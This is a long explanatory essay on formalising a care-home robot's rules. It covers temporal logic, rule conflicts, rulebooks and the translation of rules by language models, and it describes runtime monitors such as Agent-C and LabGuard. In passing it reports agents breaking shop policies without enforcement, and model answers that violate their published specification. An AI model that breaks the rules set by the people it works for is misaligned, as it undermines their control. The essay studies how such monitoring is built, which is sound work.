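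Suppose the robot spends a morning delivering tea, and its closest approach to anyone who hasn't agreed is 0.85 m. Then

robustness of R1 = min (*d* − 1) = 0.85 − 1 = −0.15

The negative sign means that the robot broke R1, and the size means that it did so by 15 cm. A morning with a closest approach of 1.02 m scores +0.02. The robot kept the rule according to that measurement, but if the distance sensor can be off by 5 cm, that result is unreliable. The −0.15 remains a violation even if the sensor was off by 10 cm.

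The score is a minimum, so it reflects only the worst moment. Half a second at 0.85 m in a narrow corridor scores the same as an hour parked 0.85 m from someone's bed, though most residents would mind the hour more.

### What the committee left open

The figure of −0.15 also depends on what *d* measures. Suppose the robot's hand reaches 0.6 m in front of the centre of its base, and the closest approach is 0.85 m measured from the hand. Measuring from the centre of the base is easier, because the navigation software already tracks that point, but the same approach then counts as 1.45 m and the run scores +0.45.

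The word "agreed" leaves more to decide. Even if asking for tea counts as agreeing, the resident may not want the robot to stay with her all afternoon. Her agreement could lapse when the robot leaves, at midnight, or when she tells it to go away. For a resident with advanced dementia, the translator has to decide whether a daughter's signature on the admission form counts as her agreement. An engineer who just needs a value for "agreed" may make these decisions without telling anyone.

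Rules about the order in which software agents act raise the same problem. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) translates a shop's policy that its customer-service agent must confirm a user's identity before doing anything else. The example formula for looking up an order requires that the agent has already searched for the user by email, that the search succeeded, that the order exists, and that it belongs to that user. The policy doesn't state the last three conditions, though the shop surely wanted them. The policy also allows identification by name and postcode, which the formula leaves out.

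### Why "likely to hurt" resists definition

R5 translates into a short formula, `G ¬(hand_over ∧ likely_to_hurt)`, but a machine can't check it until someone defines "likely_to_hurt". More careful drafting would help but wouldn't fully solve the problem.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that general words have an *open texture*, meaning that they apply clearly to some cases but leave others unsettled. For example, a rule that bans vehicles from a park plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car. Hart gave two reasons why legislators can't remove such doubts in advance. They can't foresee every combination of facts, and as a result they haven't fully decided what they want. Whoever banned vehicles had probably weighed quiet against traffic but not against a child's toy, so someone has to make that choice when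 the toy turns up.

The phrase "likely to hurt a confused resident" clearly covers a carving knife and not a cushion. An engineer could define it as "any blade, or any liquid above 60 °C". Tea at 55 °C would then count as safe for everyone, including a man whose tremor will make him spill it in his lap, and a butter knife would count as dangerous for everyone. Extra clauses for tremors and butter knives would fix those cases but, like the exceptions for bananas and eggs, would never complete the list. Each fixed definition also decides cases that nobody has considered.

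A formula for R5 is still useful. A monitor can block blades and very hot liquids without any judgement, and the planner can handle the remaining cases or ask a nurse. But the engineer shouldn't treat the 60 °C test as the meaning of R5, because the robot would then pass every check while doing things the committee meant to forbid.

### The rules of the road

*Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) reviewed efforts to formalise traffic law in LTL, STL and other logics and found no comprehensive formal set. Individual projects had been narrow. *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021) describes one that covered three German overtaking rules, and another on overtaking in Queensland that handled exceptions and conflicts by ranking the rules. Yet traffic law looks much easier to formalise than a robot's constitution, because the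 rules are public, many contain numbers, and courts have argued about the wording for decades. Researchers also began formalising traffic rules well before anyone gave a robot a constitution.

Sartor, Wyner and Contissa (2025), in *Mind the Gaps*, studied the junction rules in Britain's Highway Code. Rule 171 tells drivers that they must stop behind the line at a stop sign and then wait for a safe gap in the traffic. The requirement to stop is easy to translate. A "safe gap" is harder because it depends on the speed of the oncoming cars, the weather and how quickly the driver's own car accelerates, and the rule gives no figure. Other rules ask drivers to "take extra care". Sartor and colleagues point out that people know how to interpret such phrases but that we can't assume an automated vehicle does, so the translator may have to add common-sense rules that the Code leaves out. They regard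 vagueness and open texture as the main obstacle to a faithful translation. Their simulation also assumes that the vehicle's sensor readings are correct, so it doesn't address the problem of grounding.

Even a rule about a painted line takes work to formalise. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026) collects twenty rules about the solid white line from German court decisions. Under one of them, a driver on a road with such a line must not use the oncoming lane when overtaking. To formalise this rule, a translator has to add facts that are only implicit in the sentence: the road has a lane in each direction, the line separates them, and the ban covers only overtaking that uses the oncoming lane.

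Zin and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to translate 20 rules into the logic programming language Prolog. It got 12 right when given ordinary sentences and 19 worked examples, and 11 when the sentences were rewritten in a stricter form of English. The best method got 15 right without any examples. It told the model to identify who does what under which conditions, then describe the road scene, including everything the rule leaves unsaid, and only then write the formula. The ranking is uncertain with so few rules, but the improvement makes sense because much of the work was filling in what the sentences omitted.

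### Letting a language model translate

Translation by hand needs someone who understands the logic and someone who understands the care home, preferably working together. Using a language model is cheaper. The prompt usually includes an explanation of the symbols, a few examples, and a request for a formula and a list of what each proposition in it stands for.

In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) tested six models on 15 sentences from real software requirements. Each model translated each sentence five times, and they checked all 450 formulas by hand. On the first try, the share of correct formulas ranged from 63% for GPT 5-mini to 83% for GPT 5.2. Given five tries, each model produced at least one correct formula for 87% to 93% of the sentences. The extra tries help only if someone can identify the correct formula,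 and a person who can do that may not need the model. All six models date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

The kinds of error matter more than the ranking. Only two of the recorded errors were syntax errors. In 32 cases the model left out part of the sentence, in 29 it formulated a proposition badly, and in 23 the formula could be true even when the system was violating the requirement. A program that checks only syntax would have accepted nearly all of the faulty formulas.

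Missing exceptions are the hardest errors to spot. One sentence allowed operators to override a system manually except under two conditions, and only 17% of the first-try translations were correct. A typical wrong formula amounted to "if neither condition holds, the override is permitted". This never forbids the override, because the formula is true whenever either condition holds, whether or not the override is permitted. A care home would have the same problem if it translated "the robot may enter bedrooms, except at night" as `G (¬night → may_enter)`, which looks correct but doesn't forbid the robot from entering at night.

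Another common fault is wrong scope, where an operator covers too little or too much of the sentence. *ReasonSTL* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an antenna whose tilt must stay below 1.2 degrees for two minutes and, whenever it exceeds 0.8, drop below 0.5 within 15 seconds. The paper's own model closed a bracket too early, so the formula enforced the recovery rule only at the first instant. The equivalent mistake with R1 and R3 is `G (¬agreed → d ≥ 1) ∧ (fallen → F[0,10] call)`. The G doesn't cover the second half, so a robot that ignores a later fall still satisfies that half as long as nobody was on the floor when the run began.

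Models also invent predicates. Given "if the current surges past 75 amperes", GPT-5.4 wrote `rise(current > 75)`, which applies only at the instant the current crosses 75. The sentence meant any time the current is above 75, so unlike R3, it doesn't need `rise`. Ye and colleagues found invented events in 30 of the 75 wrong GPT-5.4 formulas they analysed, and errors in signal names in 26. On a robot, a formula might refer to `resident_is_comfortable` when no sensor or program supplies that value. *GinSign* (2025) therefore scores translations twice, once for the formula's structure alone and once also requiring every proposition to refer to the right thing in the system.

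Scores depend heavily on how researchers mark the answers. Ye and colleagues first counted a formula as correct only if it matched a reference formula, apart from harmless differences such as the order of terms. On English sentences, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 26% and their own small model, trained for the task, scored 51%. When people judged the meaning of 100 sampled answers, both scored 53%. Much of the trained model's lead had come from learning the benchmark's conventions, such as writing `rpm` instead of `rotational_speed`. The reference formulas can also be wrong. One sentence required a robot's hand to stay within 5 cm of a target, but its reference formula set the limit at about 5 mm.

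A formula can be checked without a reference by translating it back into English and comparing the result with the original. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026) automates this by using a language model to grade the match on logic, order and timing, and withholds the formula if the score is too low. In one example, a formula with the wrong time window scored 40 out of 100 on timing. This check should catch many errors of scope. It is less useful for the problems in R1, whose formula translates back as "at all times, if the person has not agreed, the distance is at least 1 m". The committee would approve that sentence at once, although "agreed" and "distance" are still undefined.

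### LabGuard

Most of these studies stop at the formula. Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LabGuard*, follow laboratory safety rules all the way to a simulated robot. Instead of a general logic, they use a form with six fields. For hydrochloric acid and the instruction not to mix it with sodium hypochlorite (bleach), the fields are:

- type of constraint: chemical incompatibility
- substances: the two chemicals
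- actions covered: pour, transfer and mix
- condition: the destination container must not already hold an incompatible substance
- severity: high
- response: block the action

A program turns the completed form into a monitor, using a library of ready-made checks. Before each movement, the monitor compares the proposed action with the state of the containers, then allows, changes or blocks the action. No language model runs at that stage, so the result doesn't vary with a model's interpretation of the rule.

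Yang and colleagues collected 203 rules from safety manuals, chemical hazard statements and experts, and paraphrased them to get 812 examples. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to fill in the form, and used a simple pattern-matching program to help with chemical names. On rules from sources it wasn't trained on, the model scored 79.4 out of 100 for identifying the actions a rule covers, on a measure that penalises both missed and extra actions, but it reproduced the exact condition only 23.1% of the time.

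The paper's main safety result is a fall in unsafe events from 39.5% to 23.8% of simulated episodes. Both figures come from robots with monitors. The 39.5% is for monitors built from the same model's translations before training, and plain pattern matching did better, at 34.2%. The result shows that better translation makes better monitors, but not how much monitors reduce unsafe events compared with having none. Both figures are also averages, and results varied a lot between rule sources.

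A separate replay of 100 scripted scenarios, 70 of them unsafe, is more informative. Without a safety layer, 7 accidents were prevented. LabGuard's monitors caught 41, and monitors built from the human annotators' translations caught 54. No translation could have caught the remaining 16, because the library had no check for hazards such as a reaction that gives off heat. So 13 of LabGuard's 29 misses came from translation and 16 from the limits of the form. A care home that translated its rules into a similar form would need to know what the form can't express, since even a perfect translator would miss it.

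In live simulation, the monitors intervened in fewer than 0.5% of control steps, and the robot completed its tasks at least as often as before. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that simulation tests alone don't establish safety in a real laboratory, where sensors are noisy and someone may have mislabelled a bottle.

### A proof about the wrong rule

Kamath and colleagues built a system, Agent-C, that checks each action of a software agent against formal rules before the agent can carry it out. In their tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied with the rules 77.4% of the time without Agent-C and 100% of the time with it. One shop policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. The formula for this policy accepts the original method or any payment method whose name contains "gift_card". Kamath and colleagues call this a faithful translation, but it omits the requirement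 that the gift card exist. Another part of the shop's software may well reject a card that doesn't exist, but Agent-C's guarantee covers only the formula.

A proof about a formula doesn't show that the formula means what the sentence means. An engineer could prove that the centre of the robot's base never comes within 1 m of a person who hasn't agreed. Even if the proof is flawless, the robot's hand could still be 0.4 m from that person's face. No further proof would reveal the mistake, because the sentence has no formal meaning that a computer could compare with the formula. People have to make that comparison, but most members of a care-home committee can't read STL.

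Newcomb and Ochoa suggest giving such readers a plain explanation of each formula and a picture of it as a timeline. The committee could also judge cases instead of symbols. An engineer describes separate runs in which the robot passes a sleeping resident at 0.85 m, stretches an arm across someone's lap while its base stays well back, or approaches a woman who agreed yesterday. The committee decides which runs break R1, and the engineer compares its answers with the formula's results. If they differ, either the formula or the sentence has to change. Agreement confirms the formula only for the runs the committee judged.

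## Finding and resolving conflicts between rules

In "Runaround", the 1942 story that introduced Asimov's Three Laws, two of the laws conflict. Two men stationed on Mercury send a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium, which they need to keep their base running. The Second Law requires Speedy to obey, but there is danger near the selenium pool, and the Third Law requires the robot to protect itself. Obedience outranks self-protection, so Speedy should go in. But the men gave the order casually, and Speedy's makers had strengthened its Third Law because the robot was expensive. The Third Law's effect grows as Speedy nears the danger, while the order's effect stays constant. At a certain distance the two balance, and Speedy runs in circles around the pool. As Sermanet and colleagues recount, the loop ends only when a human deliberately walks into the danger, because the First Law then outweighs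 the other two.

Asimov's laws have an explicit order, but it doesn't help here because the robot treats the order as a set of weights. A weak reason under a higher law can lose to a strong reason under a lower one. A robot that applied the ranking strictly would have gone for the selenium regardless of the damage. The care-home constitution has no ranking, so its writers have to find the conflicts, decide which rule gives way in each, and make sure the robot applies each decision as intended.

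### Four conflicts in five rules

A resident who never agreed to be approached falls and loses consciousness. R3 requires the robot to come within 0.7 m of him, but R1 requires it to stay at least 1 m away unless he has agreed to be approached. If he were awake, the robot could ask from across the room, and a "yes" would resolve the conflict. Anyone who reads the two rules and considers that an unconscious person can't consent can find this conflict without knowing anything about the building.

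Whether a fall in a fire doorway brings R3 into conflict with R4 depends on the floor plan. Suppose the home counts a strip of floor around each fire door as part of the doorway, and someone falls in the middle of it. If we treat the person as a point, a robot just outside the strip is half the strip's depth away from them. R3 allows 0.7 m, so the rules conflict only if the strip is more than 1.4 m deep.

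When a resident asks for hot tea, R2 requires the robot to bring it, but R5 forbids handing her anything likely to hurt her. Whether these rules conflict depends on what "likely to hurt" means for that cup and that resident. Without a fixed temperature limit, the planner decides this each time, and people may not notice that it is doing so.

R3 can also conflict with itself. If two people fall in different rooms, it requires the robot to stay within 0.7 m of both. Comparing rules in pairs, as the Auto-Merge procedure does when it assembles a constitution, can't reveal this conflict because it involves only one rule.

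### Rules that a solver can check

Several research groups, mainly in York and Toronto, have built software that searches for conflicts automatically. They work with SLEEC rules, named after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms that the rules express. The format is close to English, so that lawyers and ethicists can write it:

`when` trigger `then` response `within` time `unless` exception `then` other response

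Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, give an example from ALMI, a prototype robot that helps people with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. One of its rules deals with smoke:

`when SmokeDetectorAlarm then CallEmergencySupport within 2 minutes`

A second rule, for falls, requires the robot to make the same call within four minutes of the trigger `HumanOnFloor`. If the person doesn't assent (`not humanAssents`), an exception forbids the call for those four minutes.

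Names with a capital letter are events, and names with a small letter are measures, which the robot can look up at any moment.

Suppose a woman falls at minute 0 and refuses. The robot must not call until minute 4. If the smoke alarm goes off at minute *a*, the robot must call by minute *a* + 2. Whenever *a* + 2 ≤ 4, the whole period for making the call lies inside the ban, so an alarm in the first two minutes leaves no way to keep both rules. An alarm at minute 3 causes no conflict, because the robot can call between minutes 4 and 5. (The paper's explanation gives the ban as three minutes, in which case only an alarm in the first minute would cause a conflict.)

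A satisfiability checker can do this reasoning for a whole set of rules. This program searches for values that make all the formulas in a list true together, and it can prove when none exist. In *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024) translate SLEEC rules into logic and express each possible defect as a question about runs, which are sequences of timed events. To check a rule, their tool searches for a run in which the rule's trigger occurs and every rule is kept. If no such run exists, the rule has a *vacuous conflict*, meaning that some rule is broken whenever it is triggered.

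Most conflicts arise only in some circumstances, as with the smoke alarm. These *situational conflicts* are harder to detect, because the tool must find a sequence of events that has broken no rule so far but will break one however it continues. Feng and colleagues look for cases where a ban covers the whole time allowed for a required response. Every conflict this method finds is real, given the formulas, but it misses conflicts in which no ban blocks the response when it is triggered.

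The tool also checks whether the rules allow the system to do what it is supposed to do. In one example, a robot must call support within 10 minutes of a fall and leave the user within 15 minutes of the call. The robot can follow both rules, but it must then leave within 25 minutes of the fall. If its designers wanted it to stay with the user for half an hour, the rules are too restrictive.

Repairing a conflict can be harder than finding it. For the smoke alarm, Calinescu and colleagues suggest cutting the ban on calling to one minute, which works because a two-minute window can't fit inside a one-minute ban. But the robot would then be free to call against the woman's wishes after a minute even when there is no smoke. Adding "unless there is smoke" to the fall rule would fail here. In the semantics that Feng and colleagues define, the robot checks a rule's conditions when the trigger occurs,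 so the exception would cover only smoke that was already there when she fell.

In the care-home rules, such a checker would find the conflict between R1 and R3 straight away, because nothing rules out a fallen resident who hasn't agreed. It would find the doorway conflict only if someone specified that the robot can't reach the person without standing in the doorway. For the tea, it would report a conflict whenever the measure `likelyToHurt` is true, but it couldn't determine when that is. It would probably miss the conflict between the two falls, because an event such as `PersonFallen` doesn't include a name. Unless the translator writes a separate event for each resident, a robot that goes to either person satisfies the rule for both.

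### Twenty conflicts in 233 rules

Feng and colleagues tried their tool, LEGOS-SLEEC, on nine systems, including ALMI, a robot that helps people dress, and a system that directs patients through emergency triage. An ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers divided the systems among themselves, wrote 233 rules, and reviewed them by hand. The tool then analysed each system in less than a minute.

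| Defect | What it means | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuous conflict | Whenever the rule applies, the system breaks some rule | 0 |
| Situational conflict | This happens only in some circumstances | 20 |
| Redundancy | Removing the rule would change nothing | 8 |
| Over-restrictiveness | The rules prevent something the system is for | 2 |
| Insufficiency | The system can keep every rule and still do something undesirable | 38 |

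These are the defects the rule-writers accepted as real, and they dismissed six more reports of insufficiency. The table's total is 68, but the paper's abstract gives 62, and *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025), a later description of the tool, gives 40. The paper's text and results table both give 20 situational conflicts, so that is probably the safest figure to use.

The people who wrote the rules had already reviewed them by hand, and all 20 conflicts remained. Each involved two or three rules and depended on two or three of the system's 20 to 33 measures, so a reader would have had to think of the right combination to find it. Eight came from one system, which monitors whether a driver is paying attention, and three systems had none. The hand review may explain why the tool found no vacuous conflicts, since people can spot a rule that always clashes with another.

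The rule-writers were co-authors of the paper, although Feng and colleagues kept them separate from the tool's developers. The study also had no comparison group that spent longer checking by hand. It is good evidence that careful people leave conflicts in their rules, but it doesn't show how many the tool missed. A clean result also doesn't rule out faults in the translation, such as an "agreed" that never expires.

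Across all kinds of defects, 60% of the writers' changes added a rule, 23% refined one, and only 10% deleted any. A constitution repaired this way will tend to grow, and every new rule can conflict with the old ones, so someone has to run the check again after each repair.

### Exceptions, weights and ranks

The simplest way to resolve a known conflict is to write an exception. R1 could end with "unless the person has fallen", and the committee would understand it without training in logic. Defeasible deontic logic gets the same effect by letting one rule override another, as *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (2026) does for its robot laws.

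Exceptions to exceptions need more care. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) discusses a healthcare robot that must open the curtains when the user asks, unless the user is undressed, unless the user is highly distressed. Some earlier formal versions treated "unless" as a logical "or", which leads to inconsistencies when exceptions nest. The paper instead gives each exception its own response, so the robot opens the curtains for a highly distressed user even if the user is undressed. A rule set can need many exceptions. The dressing robot in the LEGOS-SLEEC study had 39 in 31 rules, and each exception covers only a conflict that somebody has already found.

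Ranking the rules also covers conflicts that nobody has thought of. In *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026), language-model agents in simulated societies follow the highest-priority rule that applies. This method is simple, but too crude for a robot that moves among people. With R3 at the top, the robot might hurry to a fallen man by brushing past three people who haven't agreed, even if a slightly longer route would keep it a metre from all of them. A better method finds the movements that break the top rule least, then picks from those the ones that break the next rule least, and so on. Mathematicians call this a lexicographic order, because dictionaries sort words the same way, letter by letter.

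Engineers often use weights instead, which brings back Speedy's problem. Suppose the software chooses the distance *d* from the unconscious man by minimising a weighted sum of squared violations:

*w*₃(*d* − 0.7)² + *w*₁(1 − *d*)²

for distances between 0.7 m and 1 m. The minimum is at

*d* = (0.7*w*₃ + *w*₁) / (*w*₃ + *w*₁)

If R3 counts twice as much as R1, the robot stops at 0.8 m and breaks both rules. If R3 counts a hundred times as much, it stops at 0.703 m. *Lexicographic Descent* (2024) uses weights that can imitate a ranking by making the lower rules count for less and less, but how far apart the weights must be depends on the choices the software is comparing. With a lexicographic order that ranks R3 first, the robot stops at exactly 0.7 m, which keeps R3 and breaks R1 by as little as possible.

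Strict ranks have the opposite fault, since the smallest gain on a high rule justifies any loss on a lower one.

Engineers call the search for the least bad movement *minimum-violation planning*. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) explains that engineers need a formal way to justify breaking some rules because, in general, nobody can guarantee that a system will keep all of them under all conditions. In *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (2013), each rule has a reward, and an algorithm finds the plan with the highest total reward for the rules it keeps. This method treats a rule as either kept or broken, so once the robot has to break R1, distances of 0.9 m and 0.1 m count the same.

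### Working out a choice with a rulebook

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, developed a more flexible kind of ranking for nuTonomy's self-driving cars. Each rule is a function *r* that gives every possible outcome *x* a violation score *r*(*x*), with zero for full compliance. The score should measure what matters when the rule has to be broken. For a speed limit, they suggest counting the time spent above it, so that a car that has to speed does so as briefly as possible.

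A *rulebook* is a set of such rules with an order of priority, which doesn't have to be complete. One rule may rank above another, two may have the same rank, or their authors may leave them unranked. Outcome *x* is at least as good as outcome *y* if, for every rule that *x* breaks more than *y* does, there is a higher rule that *x* breaks less:

for every *r* with *r*(*x*) > *r*(*y*), there is some *r*′ > *r* with *r*′(*x*) < *r*′(*y*)

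Suppose the committee ranks R3 above both R1 and R4, but doesn't compare R1 with R4. R3's score is the distance beyond 0.7 m. R1's score is the total shortfall below 1 m across everyone who hasn't agreed. R4's score is the time the robot stands in the doorway. An unconscious resident lies in the middle of a doorway strip 2 m deep, and the nurse is ten minutes away. The first two rows of the table show the robot's options.

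| Where the robot waits | R3 | R1 | R4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the doorway, 1 m from the fallen person | 0.3 m | 0 m | 0 min |
| In the doorway, 0.7 m from the fallen person | 0 m | 0.3 m | 10 min |
| *Second fall:* in the doorway, away from the sleeper | 0 m | 0.3 m | 10 min |
| *Second fall:* outside the doorway, 0.6 m from the sleeper | 0 m | 0.7 m | 0 min |

The robot waits in the doorway for ten minutes because this breaks R3 less than waiting outside would, and no rule ranks above R3. Waiting in the doorway breaks R1 and R4 more, but both rank below R3.

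The committee might not like this answer, because the robot adds to the obstruction in a fire exit for ten minutes to be 30 cm closer to someone it has already reported. If R4 ranked above R3, the robot would wait just outside. A committee that put falls first because people matter more than doorways would discover this consequence only by working through a case with numbers.

The lower two rows describe another fall, beside a fire doorway, with a resident asleep in a chair nearby. She hasn't agreed to be approached either. Furniture leaves the robot two places within 0.7 m of the fallen person, one in the doorway and the other 0.6 m from the sleeper. Both satisfy R3. The doorway is worse for R4, and the place near the chair is worse for R1. Neither rule ranks above the other, so neither outcome is at least as good as the other, and the rulebook leaves the case undecided.

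Censi and colleagues consider this freedom useful because a specification needn't settle details that nobody cares about. Before the planner runs, developers add priorities until the order is complete. Here, the robot goes to the chair if R4 ranks above R1, and into the doorway if R1 ranks above R4. If nobody chooses, the result may depend on an arbitrary detail, such as which option the software lists first.

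Developers can also give R1 and R4 the same rank and merge them into one score, such as *c* × (metres short) + (minutes in the doorway). The doorway then scores 0.3*c* + 10 and the chair 0.7*c*. These scores are equal at *c* = 25, so the robot waits beside the sleeper when *c* is lower and blocks the fire exit when it is higher. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) explains that rulebooks include both older methods as special cases: a weighted sum when every rule has the same rank, and a strict ranking when the rules form a single line.

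Censi and colleagues reported that nuTonomy's production software was already using a rulebook of about 15 rules. They estimated that covering all the driving rules in Massachusetts or Singapore, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals, would take about 200 rules in a dozen priority groups. A single priority order may not suit every situation. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for automated driving, gives the example of an ambulance on duty, for which making progress may outrank rules about the road. A care home might likewise rank R4 below R3 on an ordinary day and above it once the fire alarm sounds.

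### Two falls at once

Ranking the rules can't settle the case of two people who have fallen in different rooms, because the conflict is between two applications of R3. The result depends on how the engineer scores R3. Suppose the two people lie 20 m apart along a corridor. If the score is the robot's distance from whichever person is further away, the best place to wait is halfway between them, 10 m from each, which leaves the robot stuck between two demands, as Speedy was. Scoring by STL robustness would give the same result, since it reflects only the worst violation.

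If the score is instead the number of fallen people with nobody within 0.7 m, waiting with either person scores 1 and waiting in the middle scores 2. The robot will then stay with one of them, but the score doesn't determine which. The committee could tell the robot to go to the nearer person, or to the one who doesn't answer when it calls out. The committee could also rewrite R3 to make the robot call a nurse for everyone who falls but stay with only one. Each option requires a decision about people that the constitution didn't contain.

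### Handing the decision to a person

A robot can also ask for approval before it breaks a rule. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) describes an automated car that first looks for a movement that keeps every rule, and looks for the least bad movement only if it finds none. Because the car would then be breaking a rule on purpose, the paper recommends that a safety operator or an automated verification system approve such manoeuvres.

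In a care home this seems sensible for the hot tea, since the resident can wait while the robot asks a nurse. It helps less after a fall. The robot could add a question to the call it is already making to a nurse, but it must either stay where it is or move while it waits for her answer. If it stays 3 m from the person, it may be breaking R3. So the constitution needs a default for the time before a human decides, and setting that default means ranking the conflicting rules.

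### What language models do with conflicting prose

Most of these methods need formulas or scores. A planner that has only the constitution's text must still choose an action when rules conflict, and different models may choose differently. The best evidence of this comes from chatbots. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) started from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. They drew 150,000 random pairs and had three language models write requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. In one request, a user wanted a paragraph promising the company's board, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud would definitely halve its IT costs. Adding versions that leaned towards one value or the other brought the total to more than 410,000 requests.

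Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI then answered each request. For each request, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale from 0 (strongly against a value) to 6 (strongly for it) and used it to score each answer. Disagreement was the standard deviation of the twelve scores on whichever of the two values divided the models more. In a varied subset of 300,000 requests, more than 70,000 produced substantial disagreement across most of the models.

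That number doesn't show that any particular document is contradictory, because the four companies train their models in different ways. A second part of the study compared five OpenAI models that share one published specification. Three language models judged, by majority vote, whether each answer complied with it. The judges flagged all five answers as non-compliant or ambiguous in 0.7% of cases where the models largely agreed, and in 9.7% of cases where the models disagreed most. A case in which five different answers all seem to violate the specification may have no compliant answer.

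Zhang and colleagues read some of these cases and found real conflicts. OpenAI's specification tells models to assume that users have good intentions and also restricts risky information. When a request could serve either research or harm, a model violates the restriction if it answers and fails to assume good intentions if it refuses. R2 and R5 conflict in much the same way, but over tea rather than information.

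The link between conflicting text and diverging models is plausible but not proven. A hard question could produce both varied answers and strict verdicts even if the text were consistent. Repairing the text and checking whether the models then agreed would test the link directly. The judges were also unreliable. Each pair agreed on 68% to 77% of answers, and their overall agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of these disagreements to different readings of the specification, not to oversights. People have the same difficulty, as *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes about law, but a legal system has courts that can settle a reading for everyone.

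All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may handle the same requests differently. This matters for a care home because if the supplier replaces the planner in an update, the robot may start resolving conflicts between R1 and R3 differently, even though the constitution hasn't changed. Stating in the constitution which rule takes priority would at least give every model the same instruction.

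### Who sets the ranking

So far, engineers have often decided which rules take priority, as the AutoRT team did when it ranked self-protection above obedience. That was reasonable for a research fleet with human supervisors, but a care home might want a robot that risks damaging its arm to obey a nurse.

In an experiment with planning software, Censi and colleagues found that ranking collisions by fault changed which vehicle a car hit. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s when two vehicles seemed to appear about 12 m ahead, too close for it to stop. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the car swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more time to brake. When collisions that were the car's own fault ranked above collisions caused by others, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle coming the wrong way. This impact was faster, but the car was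 not to blame. A manufacturer has an obvious interest in avoiding blame, while the people in the cars may have a different interest.

Censi and colleagues conclude that engineers shouldn't make such choices. They want national or global regulations, developed after an informed public debate, to set the priorities that concern safety and liability, and would leave the rest to manufacturers. The only priority they consider beyond dispute is that human safety comes first.

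In the care home, authority over the rules is more scattered. Fire regulations may prevent the committee from ranking R4 below any other rule. How close the robot should stay to someone who has fallen is partly a medical question. R1 protects each resident's wishes, so the home could remove much of its conflict with R3 without ranking the two, by asking residents in advance whether the robot may approach them if they fall. Most would probably say yes. For anyone who says no, the conflict remains, and rewording the rules wouldn't resolve it. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a similar clash, between notifying a caregiver and respecting a person's privacy, as a trade-off between preventing harm and respecting autonomy.

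Software can now also propose answers to such questions. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025) describes an assistant that explains each conflict in plain language and suggests adding, combining, removing or modifying a rule. Experts in law, ethics and psychology tried it for up to 25 minutes per task. The explanations should help a committee that can't read formulas. The suggestions are riskier, since a tired committee may accept a repair like the one-minute ban on calling for help to make the warning disappear.

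Calinescu and colleagues propose that ethicists, lawyers, regulators, developers and users write the rules and settle the conflicts together. In their process, stopping the project is a valid outcome if the group can't find a stable combination of rules and abilities for the robot.

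## Finding situations the rules do not cover

No rule in the constitution covers a visitor who asks the care-home robot for a glass of water. The committee can fix this by adding visitors to R2. Finding out how many other situations the rules do not cover is harder, and the search depends on what the committee means by a complete set of rules.

### Three meanings of "complete"

In *Normative Systems* (1971), the Argentine legal philosophers Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin defined exactly what it means for rules to have no gaps. The rules must give an answer for every combination of the facts they treat as relevant, a property called *coverage* here. It can be checked by listing those facts, forming every combination, and looking for any that the rules leave unanswered.

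*Lagunas axiológicas y relevancia normativa* (Rodríguez, 1999) gives an example of a gap in Argentina's Civil Code. Someone in possession of another person's house transfers it to a third party, and the true owner wants it back. Under the code, the outcome depended on whether the person who transferred the house acted in good faith, whether the recipient did, and whether the recipient paid. These three yes-or-no facts give eight combinations, and the code did not specify an outcome for the one in which both acted in good faith and the recipient paid.

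Engineers also want *freedom from deadlock*, which means that in every state the robot can reach, at least one available action keeps all the rules. Coverage doesn't guarantee this, because rules can cover a situation and still conflict. Ratti and Rodríguez (2015), in *On Coherence as a Formal Property of Normative Systems*, prove that a system with contradictory rules about an action is complete about that action, because completeness requires the rules to forbid the action or permit it, and contradictory rules do both. The case of the unconscious resident who never agreed to be approached therefore passes the coverage test, even though the robot cannot keep both R1 and R3.

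The committee cares most about *endorsement*, which means that the people who wrote the rules would accept the answer. Alchourrón and Bulygin studied one way an answer can fail this test, which they called an axiological gap. The rules give an answer but leave out a fact that should have changed it. In their example, a German case from 1927, a doctor had ended a pregnancy to save a woman whom it had made suicidal. The Penal Code punished abortion without distinction, but the courts acquitted him because they considered the danger to her life relevant. R2 has the same defect in the handbag case, since it leaves out who owns the thing a resident asks for.

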